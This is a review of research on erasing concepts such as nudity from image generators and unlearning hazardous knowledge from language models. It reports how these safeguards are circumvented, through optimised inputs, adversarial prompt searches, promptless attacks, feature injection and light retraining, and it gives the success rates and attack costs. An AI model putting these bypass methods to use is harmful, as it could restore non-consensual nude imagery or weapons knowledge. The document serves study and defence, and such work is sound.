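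Suppose that one of the thousands of numbers in the frozen copy's noise estimate is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "dog", so the prompt raises it by 0.3. With η set to 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the trained copy learns to lower the number by 0.3 instead. Guidance then magnifies the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt. With the guidance setting w at 2, the original model's guided estimate is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.1. The edited model's is 3 × (−0.1) − 2 × 0.2 = −0.7, assuming that training has left its estimate without a prompt at 0.2. The prompt therefore shifts the guided estimate down by 0.9 in the edited model, compared with up by 0.9 in the original, which steers the picture away from dogs.

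Pham and colleagues also give the idea in terms of probability:

new probability of a picture ∝ old probability ÷ P(c | picture)^η

P(c | picture) is the probability that the picture shows the concept, according to the original model. If the concept is "dog" and η is 1, a picture that is 90% likely to show a dog becomes nine times less likely than before, relative to one that is 10% likely to show a dog.

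ESD doesn't need any new pictures, because its targets come from what the frozen copy has already learned about dogs. *CRCE* (2025) describes this as the method's main attraction, but criticises ESD for ignoring other concepts, whether related to the target or not. Another weakness is that the loss covers only prompts that name the concept, so it doesn't directly change how the model continues a picture without a prompt.

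ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the image network, and suits things that people ask for by name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), ESD-u is for concepts such as nudity that a developer wants to erase regardless of the prompt.

### Rewriting the tables that read the prompt

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaces the training with a single calculation. Its method, UCE, edits weights in the cross-attention layers, which turn the text into signals for the image network. The developer lists the phrases to erase, a replacement for each, and the phrases to leave alone. The replacement for an artist's name might be "art", and the replacement for nudity is an empty prompt.

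If W₀ is an original table and c is the list of numbers that represents a phrase, W₀c is the signal the table produces for it. UCE looks for a new table W that minimises

Σ over erased phrases |Wc − W₀c*|² + Σ over kept phrases |Wc − W₀c|²

where c* represents the replacement phrase. The first sum is small when the new table treats each erased phrase like its replacement. The second is small when the kept phrases produce the same signals as before. As with fitting a straight line to points, a formula gives the best answer directly, and the edit takes less than a minute.

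UCE can also erase many concepts at once, but erasing too many makes the pictures much worse. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists and measured general picture quality with FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better). The original model scored 14.49. The score was 15.09 with 100 artists erased and 72.40 with 500.

UCE changes the signals that certain phrases produce and leaves the rest of the image network, which turns signals into shapes and textures, unchanged. If some other input produces the old signal, the network should still be able to draw the erased thing. The paper describes erasure from the weights as removing the model's knowledge of a concept, which is a stronger claim than the edit supports.

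### Training against the attacks

Pham and colleagues circumvented all seven erasure methods published by September 2023 without changing the edited models' weights. Developers responded by including such attacks in training.

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced AdvUnlearn, which has two nested loops. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes the inner loop as a search for prompts that still bring the concept back, and the outer loop as ESD-style erasure. The search restarts after each change to the model and finds prompts that the change missed. This repeated erasure badly damaged ordinary pictures, so the developers added a penalty for drifting from the original model on a set of harmless prompts.

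AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, the part of the model that turns the prompt into numbers. Its developers found that this resisted adversarial prompts better than editing the image network did, and that other diffusion models could use the same edited encoder. But the edit can't block anything that reaches the image network without passing through the encoder.

STEREO, also from 2024, first collects a varied set of inputs that recover the concept, by alternating between searching for them and erasing what it finds. It then fine-tunes the model against the whole set while trying to preserve everything else.

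### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which erasure could work. In avoidance, a form of suppression, the model steers away from the concept when the prompt asks for it, but can still draw it. In destruction, which is closer to removal, the model becomes less likely to draw the concept whatever the input. Ordinary prompts aren't enough to tell the two apart.

They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, and three painting styles. The methods were UCE, STEREO, the two versions of ESD, RECE, gradient ascent and a task-vector method. RECE repeats a UCE-like edit on whatever still recovers the concept. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make pictures of the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then changes the original's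 weights in the opposite direction.

Lu and colleagues used four kinds of probe: they searched for inputs that would bring the concept back, supplied part of a picture, added extra noise during generation, and traced what the model drew instead as the erasure got stronger. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the share in which it recognised other concepts when the prompt asked for them.

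| Method | Ordinary prompts | Optimised input | Extra noise | First 10 of 50 steps supplied | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
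| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

On ordinary prompts, all seven methods appear to work, with only small differences between them. The differences are much larger with optimised inputs, which raise recovery of the erased concept from 4.4% to 71.2% with UCE and from 0.0% to 6.3% with STEREO. This attack needed the model's weights, 100 example pictures of the concept and some computing time. A second attack, which searched for adversarial prompts, recovered less, at 26.8% with UCE and 3.7% with STEREO.

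An optimised input might in principle teach the model the concept instead of recovering a concept the model had retained. Pham and colleagues tested this by running the same kind of search for concepts that were probably missing from a model's training images, and the search worked much worse. UCE's 71.2% is therefore good evidence that the model could still generate most of the erased objects.

The extra-noise probe makes generation more random, without searching for an input or supplying a picture. A model that has learned to avoid a concept may then produce it by chance. Lu and colleagues made 24 pictures for each prompt and kept the one that most resembled the concept, which raises the figures somewhat. But even ordinary randomness had an effect. Under a standard random setting, the classifier recognised the erased concept in 13% to 20% of pictures from UCE and the two ESD models.

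The tracing probe gave a less precise result. As the erasure got stronger, the gradient-ascent and task-vector models tended to settle on one substitute for the concept, while the ESD models drew various things. Lu and colleagues had expected this pattern if the first two methods destroy the concept and ESD only avoids it. They say the probe can sometimes mislead, however.

Their two categories describe UCE and ESD-x well, but some other methods fit neither well. The task-vector model resisted optimised inputs about as well as STEREO did, but when given part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, it filled in a recognisable version of the rest.

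### When the input includes part of a picture

Lu and colleagues ran two tests that gave the edited model part of a picture. Both are relevant to nudification, because an undressing request also starts from a photograph. In the inpainting test, they covered the middle of a picture of the erased concept and had the model fill the gap. A classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, depending on the method, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model.

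Those very poor figures may overstate every method's failure, because the classifier was applied to the whole picture, including the area outside the mask. The mask was 225 pixels square in a picture 512 pixels square, so about 81% of the picture came from the original. A picture of a church with a blank patch in the middle might well still be classified as a church.

A second score, calculated only inside the mask, is more useful. It measures how closely the filled-in patch matches the concept's name, and it was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. Lu and colleagues found that STEREO and gradient ascent filled in little or nothing meaningful. UCE's patch was much closer to the unedited model's.

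In the other test, the edited model finished a picture that the unedited model had begun. When the unedited model supplied the first 10 steps, UCE reached 62.1%, not far below the unedited model's 78.0%, while STEREO reached 21.2%. With 5 steps, UCE reached 42.7% and STEREO 3.2%. STEREO was trained to resist adversarial inputs, but a partly generated picture is a different kind of input.

The information about the concept in the half-made picture can't explain most of UCE's result, because the gradient-ascent model was given the same kind of picture and produced the concept only 3.2% of the time. Gradient ascent had also damaged the model's ability to draw other things, so this comparison is an imperfect control.

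For an undressing request, these tests may overstate the danger. A picture of half a church already contains part of the erased concept, whereas a photograph of a clothed person supplies the face, pose and setting but no nudity, so the edited model would have to provide more by itself. Ordinary text prompts, however, understate the danger, because UCE and ESD-x change how the model responds to words, and an image editor gets much of its information from the photograph. Lu and colleagues didn't test nudity, so their results can't settle which effect is larger.

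### An audit that included nudity

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested six erasure methods and thirteen concepts, including nudity. The study used sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. This makes it easier to find the activity associated with one concept.

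The researchers compared the original model's activity on pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. Then they looked for features that responded strongly to the concept in the original model but weakly in the edited one. While the edited model generated a picture, they added the original model's values for 30 of these features back into its activity, without changing the prompt or the weights. As a control, they also added equally strong signals for randomly chosen features.

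The audit covered nudity for five of the six methods, with up to 40 test pictures each:

| Erasure method | Nudity detected after adding the concept's features | After adding random features |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 77% | 0% |
| SPEED | 74% | 0% |
| ESD-x | 71% | 6% |
| UCE | 59% | 5% |
| ESD-u | 48% | 0% |

The original model produced detectable nudity in 91% of its pictures. In the versions that Shi and colleagues tested, MACE, SPEED, UCE and ESD-x change only the cross-attention layers. ESD-u, which does not change those layers, was the hardest to reverse, but the ranking is uncertain because there were so few pictures.

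Painting styles mostly didn't come back. Of 19 combinations of style and method, only five met the audit's standard for recovery, and all five involved Georges Seurat, whose dotted technique a detector can easily confuse with other dotted painting. The failure to recover the other styles may reflect a weak probe more than successful erasure. A cruder signal, the average difference between the two sets of activity, revived styles in 37% of pictures, compared with 24% for the selected features.

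A more basic problem with interpreting the successes is that the probe takes its signal from the original model. Shi and colleagues found that the signal could bring out a concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. So when nudity reappears, the edited model may have kept the ability to draw it and lost only the signal that triggers it, or the added signal may have supplied some of what the model had lost.

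The signal was the same for every prompt and every part of the picture, so it couldn't have contained the outline of a body fitted to a particular scene. The edited model presumably drew that itself, which supports the conclusion that the erasure left much of its ability to draw nudity in place. The result doesn't show how much the model had kept, or how easily someone without the original model could use it. Measuring that would require putting the same signal into a model that had never learned to draw nudity.

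The percentages may also be too high. Shi and colleagues call their main results exploratory because they made some choices about the method using feedback from the test pictures. When they fixed every choice in advance and tried to make new pictures of cats, a concept UCE had erased, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 (15%), compared with 76% in the main results. With random features, it found none. Detectors also make mistakes, and some of the pictures counted as cats contained only fur. Shi and colleagues don't report a test of this kind for nudity.

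### What resistance costs

In Lu and colleagues' tests, STEREO blocked far more attacks than UCE but scored about 22 percentage points lower on concepts it was not meant to erase.

*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the same trade-off for nudity. The table shows how often a search for adversarial prompts succeeded, along with FID, a measure of general image quality.

| Model | Attack success | FID (lower is better) |
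|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 16.7 |
| UCE | 79.6% | 17.1 |
| ESD | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.8% | 19.3 |
| STEREO | 14.1% | 18.3 |
| SalUn | 11.3% | 33.6 |
| AEGIS | 8.5% | 17.4 |

SalUn, which retrains only the weights most relevant to the concept, resists the attack well but ruins ordinary pictures. STEREO does much better on image quality here than in Lu and colleagues' tests, which suggests that FID does not capture all of the damage.

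In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) measured how far each edited model's pictures of everyday scenes had drifted from the original's. They used a different measure, CMMD, which they consider closer to human judgement. After nudity erasure, the drift was 4 for UCE and 139 for STEREO. Optimised inputs recovered nudity 79% of the time with UCE and 4% with STEREO. Another method, DUO, seems to avoid this trade-off between low drift and low recovery on this test, with a drift of 6 and 1% recovery, but a search for adversarial prompts still recovered nudity 47% of the time.

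Their results also show that some of these attacks take little effort. With access to the model's weights, an automated search for adversarial prompts took an average of 7 to 10 minutes against UCE, ESD and MACE, and succeeded 92% of the time against each. Against STEREO it took about 15 minutes and succeeded 8% of the time, and that low success rate is a much bigger obstacle for an attacker than the extra time.

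AdvUnlearn's figure in the table above is 64.8%, but *VisualErase* reports only 0.7% for the same kind of attack. The figures differ because Li and colleagues applied every method to the image network, for a fair comparison, whereas AdvUnlearn's developers recommend editing the text encoder. Even the recommended version is vulnerable to other attacks. In the *VisualErase* tests, optimised inputs recovered nudity in 49.3% of cases, and an attack that bypassed the prompt recovered it in 44.9%. The same promptless attack succeeded 42.4% of the time on the original model, so AdvUnlearn provided no protection against it.

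Choosing a replacement close to the erased concept can reduce the damage, because the weights need to change less. *SuMa* (2025), for example, turns a garbage truck into a semi-trailer truck, and reports resistance comparable to STEREO's with better picture quality. But its tests cover narrow concepts such as objects, celebrities and styles. When Chatthee and colleagues tested it on nudity, they found that adversarial prompts still succeeded 83% of the time.

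Nudity is harder because it has no single name or appearance. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about broad concepts in general. Earlier methods that erased "violence" mostly suppressed blood but still allowed gunfights and riots. Similarly, when Li and colleagues used ESD to erase "nudity", the model's response to "naked" changed a lot, but its response to "sexual" and "erotic" changed much less.

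### The strongest defences of 2026

AEGIS deals with these related words by repeatedly searching for an input near the centre of the whole group of meanings and training the model to move away from that input rather than from the single word "nudity". To protect other abilities, it also adjusts the training when the erasure would pull the weights away from their original values. Its 8.5% attack success and FID of 17.4 are both better than STEREO's in the same tests, so the trade-off between resistance and quality isn't fixed.

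Cai and colleagues collect several typical examples of a broad concept and steer each picture away from the example closest to the prompt. On a standard set of sexual prompts, a detector flagged 1.7% of the pictures as inappropriate, compared with 54.5% for the original model and 16.4% for ESD. However, the steering is applied while the model generates a picture, so anyone running the model on their own computer can leave it out.

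*VisualErase*, from October 2026, has the best published results against recovery. It works on pictures instead of words. For nudity, its developers took 109 explicit pictures and made a second version of each in which the person wears clothes but everything else stays the same. Training then adds noise to the explicit version and teaches the model to denoise it into the clothed one. The target is

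target = (z_t − √α_t · z_clothed) ÷ √(1 − α_t)

where z_t is the noisy explicit picture, z_clothed is the clean clothed version and α_t sets the mixture of picture and noise. If the model's noise estimate equals this target, subtracting the noise leaves the clothed picture.

The model learns to give this estimate both with a prompt and without one. Training without a prompt addresses the gap in ESD. In separate tests on Van Gogh's style, the promptless attack recovered the style 66% of the time after training on only the prompted estimates, 2% after training on only the unprompted ones, and 0% after training on both. When the full training method changed only the tables that UCE edits, the attack recovered the style 46% of the time.

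For nudity, *VisualErase* compares seven attacks, six through the prompt or its numerical form and one without any prompt:

| Model | Highest success among the six prompt attacks | Promptless attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 42.4% | 14.0 |
| ESD | 46.5% | 39.0% | 13.6 |
| UCE | 14.8% | 41.5% | 14.3 |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 47.5% | 15.7 |
| VisualErase | 0.1% | 0.0% | 15.5 |

STEREO's results show that testing an erasure only against the attacks used in its training can be misleading. STEREO blocks almost every attack that works through the prompt, but the promptless attack succeeds about as often as on the original model. *VisualErase* blocks both kinds of attack with a fairly small loss of quality, although some of its pictures contain a blurred patch where the nudity would have been.

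*VisualErase*'s developers chose the attacks and ran the tests themselves. Their nudity detector may have missed a few images in which nudity reappeared, but they used the same detector for every model, so missed images are unlikely to explain the difference between 47.5% and zero. The bigger uncertainty is whether someone will find an attack they didn't consider, as happened with earlier methods. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its robust method, which erases a concept in four minutes, still fails against optimised inputs.

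### Newer models and photo editing

*VisualErase* reports results only for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and AEGIS only for versions 1.4 and 2.1. Many newer generators use flow matching, where the network predicts the direction in which the picture should change instead of the noise in it, and some lack the separate cross-attention layers that UCE edits. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes EraseAnything, which adapts ESD's training target to one such model, FLUX.

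Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, tested their method, BLOCK, on the larger models Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev (12 billion weights) and Infinity, an autoregressive generator. These models pass the encoded prompt through a narrow layer before it reaches the main image network. BLOCK replaces that layer with one that does almost the same job but separates the signal into features, then switches off the features for the unwanted concept. On FLUX, it beat earlier methods by up to 21 percentage points at erasing styles and preserved other concepts better.

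Those tests covered styles and objects in images generated from text. BLOCK acts on the prompt's signal, but in an image editor the photograph would usually enter by another route. Other prompt-based methods did poorly when Lu and colleagues supplied part of a picture, so BLOCK's results may not carry over to editing.

Other tests on FLUX have been small. Chatthee and colleagues tried to erase Barack Obama, Van Gogh's style and Mickey Mouse. The target was still recognisable in 33% of pictures after UCE, 1% after their own method and none after ESD. ESD also badly changed Donald Duck, while their method preserved other concepts better. Shi and colleagues ran their audit on a version of FLUX that no longer drew one breed of dog. The detector found the dog in 11 of 48 pictures with the selected features and 8 of 48 with random ones, a difference too small to support any conclusion.

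None of these studies tested nudity erasure in a current image editor with photographs of clothed people, the case that matters most for nudification. Most of the tests require the model's weights, so outsiders can't run them on hosted editors such as OpenAI's, but a company could run them on its own model.

For open-weight models, the timing of the edit also matters. Kumar and colleagues describe BLOCK as persistent even when an attacker has full access to the edited model, but that helps only if the developer makes the edit before the first release. If the original weights are already public, publishing an edited version can reveal which concepts the developer erased. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) identified erased concepts in seconds by comparing the two sets of weights.

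Someone who has only the edited weights can still train them further. Shi and colleagues cite work by Liu and Zhang in which light fine-tuning brought erased concepts back, and Deng and colleagues cite studies in which concepts returned after fine-tuning on harmless material. Some newer methods also try to resist this. None of the seven attacks on *VisualErase* retrained the model, so its zeros don't show how many pictures or how much computing it would take to restore nudity. They also don't show whether a model that had never learned to draw nudity would need more of either.

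## Unlearning in language models

Most of the image studies left out retraining, but it has become the main test of unlearning for language models. Results are also easier to judge in text, because the year a model gives for an event is either right or wrong, while a picture can look somewhat like a dog.

Much of this research concerns dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a multiple-choice test on biological, chemical and computer security. The released version has 3,668 questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Publishing real weapons questions could help attackers, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, borders on it or forms a part of it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A model that scores near this level probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is less informative,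 because the model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan.

### What the training changes

The developer prepares two sets of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. For instance, a model might have to forget how to make anthrax but still be able to explain how to grow yeast. Training then reduces

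total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

where λ sets the weight of the retain set. The retain loss usually penalises mistakes on the retain set or changes from the original model. The main methods differ mostly in the forget loss.

For gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training, the forget loss averaged over the forget set is

forget loss = log P(answer | question)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the original answer. This loss has no lowest value, because the logarithm keeps falling as P approaches 0. Training therefore keeps pushing hard against answers the model has already stopped giving. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

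Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), uses

forget loss = (2 ÷ β) × log(1 + (P_new ÷ P_old)^β)

where P_old is the original model's probability for the answer, P_new is the current one, and β controls how the pressure fades. If β is 1 and the answer has become 100 times less likely, the push against it is only about 2% of what it was at the start. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, which a model first learns and then has to forget. NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the material or more.

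RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, came out of the WMDP project. It changes the lists of numbers that the model produces internally as it reads, instead of targeting particular answers:

forget loss = sum over tokens of |h(t) − c × u|²

Here h(t) is the list of numbers representing token t at a chosen layer, u is a random direction and c sets its length. Training pushes the numbers for every text on the forbidden subject towards the same meaningless pattern, which leaves little usable information for the later layers. The retain loss keeps the numbers for harmless text close to their original values.

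Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, and RMU as an attempt to suppress it. In tests, though, all three have often only suppressed the knowledge.

### Testing facts that the retraining left out

A relearning test briefly retrains an unlearned model and checks whether the lost material returns. If the retraining data includes the answers to the test, a good score may only mean that the model learned them during the retraining. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by using facts that a model can't work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.

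In one test, researchers had a model unlearn the dates of a set of unrelated events, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened doesn't help a model date an unrelated one. If the retrained model can date the events it wasn't retrained on, it must have stored those dates all along, and the retraining only undid whatever was hiding them.

Deeb and Roger checked this reasoning with randomly generated names and birthdays. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays was trained on some of them and then scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not much better than guessing.

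They measured the result as

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

with both accuracies taken on the held-out facts. For Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the rate was at least 88% for every method they tried on knowledge from its original training. The methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The retraining needed only 628 questions. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem either. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, the forgotten dates still came back.

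The recovery rate somewhat overstates the attack's success because it counts lucky guesses. If a model scored 64% before unlearning and then lost all the knowledge being tested, guessing alone would give it a rate of about 39%, which is still far below 88%.

The results were quite different for facts that the model had learned only through fine-tuning just before the unlearning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate on birthdays learned this way was below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial, easily reversed changes. Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, so tests that use TOFU may make unlearning look more effective than it would be on knowledge from a model's original training.

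This test can show that knowledge was hidden, but it can't prove that it is gone, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass. The test also doesn't suit skills, because nobody can divide the ability to write code or draw a human body into independent facts. For a skill, researchers need to compare the unlearned model with one that never had the skill, as Marosi and Antal did with chess.

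### What brings the facts back

The retraining data doesn't have to include anything from the forget set, as Łucki and colleagues' ten unrelated examples showed. When harmless data brings forgotten material back, researchers call it benign relearning. An earlier study attributed this mainly to a shared topic, so that text about Harry Potter would revive forgotten facts about Harry Potter. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier study had trained on its datasets for different numbers of steps. With equal steps, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as related text.

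They then tested whether the form of the sentences mattered more. They took a version of Llama-2-7b-chat that had learned about TOFU's 200 authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The test was whether it could still give those ten authors' full names. They compared two retraining sets, one with other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and one with requests for the full names of different authors. The same-author questions had a similarity of 0.23 to the test questions, and the same-form questions 0.45. This similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is based on how many characters have to change to turn one sentence into another.

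After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same-form questions brought names back after a few updates, while even a lot of retraining on the same-author questions brought back none. The unlearning had probably taught the model to avoid a kind of sentence more than it had erased the names. Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, which made benign relearning less effective and did less damage to the rest of the model.

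Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside the network for what was hiding the knowledge. They estimated how much each neuron (one of the numbers a layer produces) pushed the model towards or away from the answer it had been trained to forget, by multiplying the neuron's value by the answer's sensitivity to it. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the pushes towards the answer should have shrunk. In most cases, they shrank less than the pushes away from it grew. The neurons that supported the answer largely still did so, but others had learned to cancel their effect. Yang and colleagues call the cancelling neurons "spurious unlearning neurons".

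They also made two models, each with about 3 billion weights, unlearn facts about celebrities and then retrained them. One retraining set was a tenth of the forget set, with the remaining facts kept for the test. The other was 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the celebrities. The Llama model scored 91.9% before unlearning and the Qwen model 78.8%, and both scored 0% after unlearning with every method in the table.

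| Method | Llama-3.2, some forgotten facts | Llama-3.2, unrelated instructions | Qwen-2.5, some forgotten facts | Qwen-2.5, unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 23.8% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 13.0% |

Random guessing would score about 33%, so scores below that are weak evidence that the model recovered any forgotten facts. Gradient ascent and RMU clearly failed when the retraining used some of those facts. NPO did better, although its score on Qwen rose to 47.9% when the retraining used three tenths of the forget set. SSIUU, Yang and colleagues' method, penalises any increase in the influences that push the model away from the answer, and its score stayed below 30% in every test.

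### Detecting hidden knowledge without retraining

Relearning tests take a lot of computation because each one requires training the model, often with several settings. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to find hidden knowledge from the model's internal activity alone. They gave a model a question about a subject and the same question without the identifying names, then subtracted the internal activity values for one from those for the other. Across many questions, these differences should point in roughly the same direction if the model has retained knowledge of the subject, and scatter if it hasn't.

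The experiment covered ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 7 to 14 billion weights. Questions about Harry Potter, which the models knew, scattered much less than questions about the fictional authors in TOFU, which they had never learned. The average gap was 0.69 on the 0-to-1 measure that best separated the two sets of questions.

It was harder to predict what knowledge would come back after unlearning. Peleg and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three of the models, then tried to recover the knowledge in several ways. When the attack put examples in the prompt, more scatter correlated with less recovery (about −0.5). That accounts for only around a quarter of the variation between models, and the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. A developer could use the measure to decide which models to test first, but a reassuring score wouldn't show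 that the knowledge was gone.

### Methods that resist relearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a more mathematical explanation of why retraining works so quickly. A model's internal activity varies a great deal along a few directions that many texts share, and only slightly along a very large number of others. Unlearning mostly changes the shared directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Under simplifying assumptions, the reversal follows

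share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−k × v × T)

where v is how much the activity varies along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and k is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variation therefore takes 100 times as many steps to reverse by the same share. Their method, MCU, leaves the main directions out when it calculates the forget loss, so that more of the change falls on the minor ones.

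A test on Llama-3.1-8B used Deeb and Roger's design, which scores the model only on facts missing from the retraining data. The best combination used MCU with two earlier techniques.

| Forgotten facts | Original model | RMU, before retraining | RMU, after retraining | Combination with MCU, before retraining | Combination with MCU, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
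| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

After retraining, scores with the combination were close to guessing. The combination also did little other damage. The model's score on a broad knowledge test stayed within about 1.5 points of the original 65.1%, while RMU cut it to between 45.5% and 56.8%. MCU doesn't fully explain these results, because when Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU alone, the computer security score still climbed back to 53.9%. They didn't test the combination against jailbreaks.

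Other recent methods also made unlearning harder to reverse by retraining. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that retraining on 60 examples raised an NPO-unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 26% to 63%, while a model with the paper's added protection reached only 36%. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) tests removal more directly by comparing its version of NPO with a model that had never trained on the forgotten data. The unlearned model stayed close to that model throughout retraining.

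However, some apparent successes come from a broken model or a weak attack. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that RMU regained 27 percentage points after modest retraining, while some models that regained little had lost their general abilities. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), one common training algorithm recovered nothing from any model, so a developer who tried only that algorithm could have concluded that every method was safe. A more effective algorithm, given some of the forgotten examples and enough training, recovered the knowledge regardless of the unlearning method. After trying many training settings, Deeb and Roger also fully recovered accuracy from a model designed to resist fine-tuning.

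High scores on ordinary tests aren't much reassurance either. In one TOFU test, *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method scored 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting the right things and keeping the rest, compared with 0.64 for NPO. Its method still did worse after retraining on the forget set. But the retraining supplied the missing answers, so some of the recovery may have been new learning.

### Teaching a fresh model

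Changing a model's behavior, even perfectly, may leave its capabilities in place. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with small models of 100 million weights. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

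When both models then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same English-only outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three had behaved nearly the same before the Korean training, but only the formerly bilingual model still had most of what it needed for Korean.

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs. A developer normally has no model that lacks the unwanted skill, so Lee and colleagues also used models that had undergone ordinary unlearning as teachers. Fresh models trained to imitate these teachers relearned the skill much more slowly than the teachers did. In some cases they were nearly as slow as models trained from the start without the unwanted material, which would give a restoration ratio close to 1 and so count as removal.

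How well the method works depends on the teacher model. In a test where the model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU produced a teacher that solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. The student model trained from it relearned the forgotten skills more easily than students with better teachers.

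Distillation into a fresh model takes about as many training steps as the original training. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of starting again:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

UNDO damages an unlearned model by mixing random noise into its weights, then trains it to copy the undamaged version. The setting α controls how much of the model is lost, from none at 0 to nearly all as it approaches 1, and β controls the size of the noise. Training stops when the damaged model has regained at least 95% of the undamaged model's performance on the retained material, or when the training data runs out. More damage makes the removed capability harder to relearn but requires more training. In small tests, UNDO at its strongest setting matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly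 filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

UNDO worked less well on dangerous knowledge. It slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and computer security material in Google's Gemma-2-2B, but it also lowered general knowledge scores by about 5 percentage points, and the overall trade-off was no better than with some simpler methods. The researchers used an α of only 0.25 because at 0.6 the model's general knowledge score was still 25% after the repair stage, no better than guessing.

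Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They could train on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google used for the original model. A company could train on many more, but it is still uncertain whether that would be enough. Dangerous biology is also harder to separate from ordinary biology than Korean is from English.

Many companies already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Applying unlearning to the large model before distilling it would add little to their costs, so doing so is one of the more practical ways to attempt to remove a capability.

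### When users can only send prompts

A poor result on a relearning test matters much less if the model is hosted and users can't retrain it. The knowledge may still be in the weights, but users can only extract it through prompts. Shankar and colleagues argue that, for hazardous knowledge, any meaningful defence requires true forgetting, the top level of their scale. That seems too strict for a hosted model, where the company can add filters and watch for repeated attacks.

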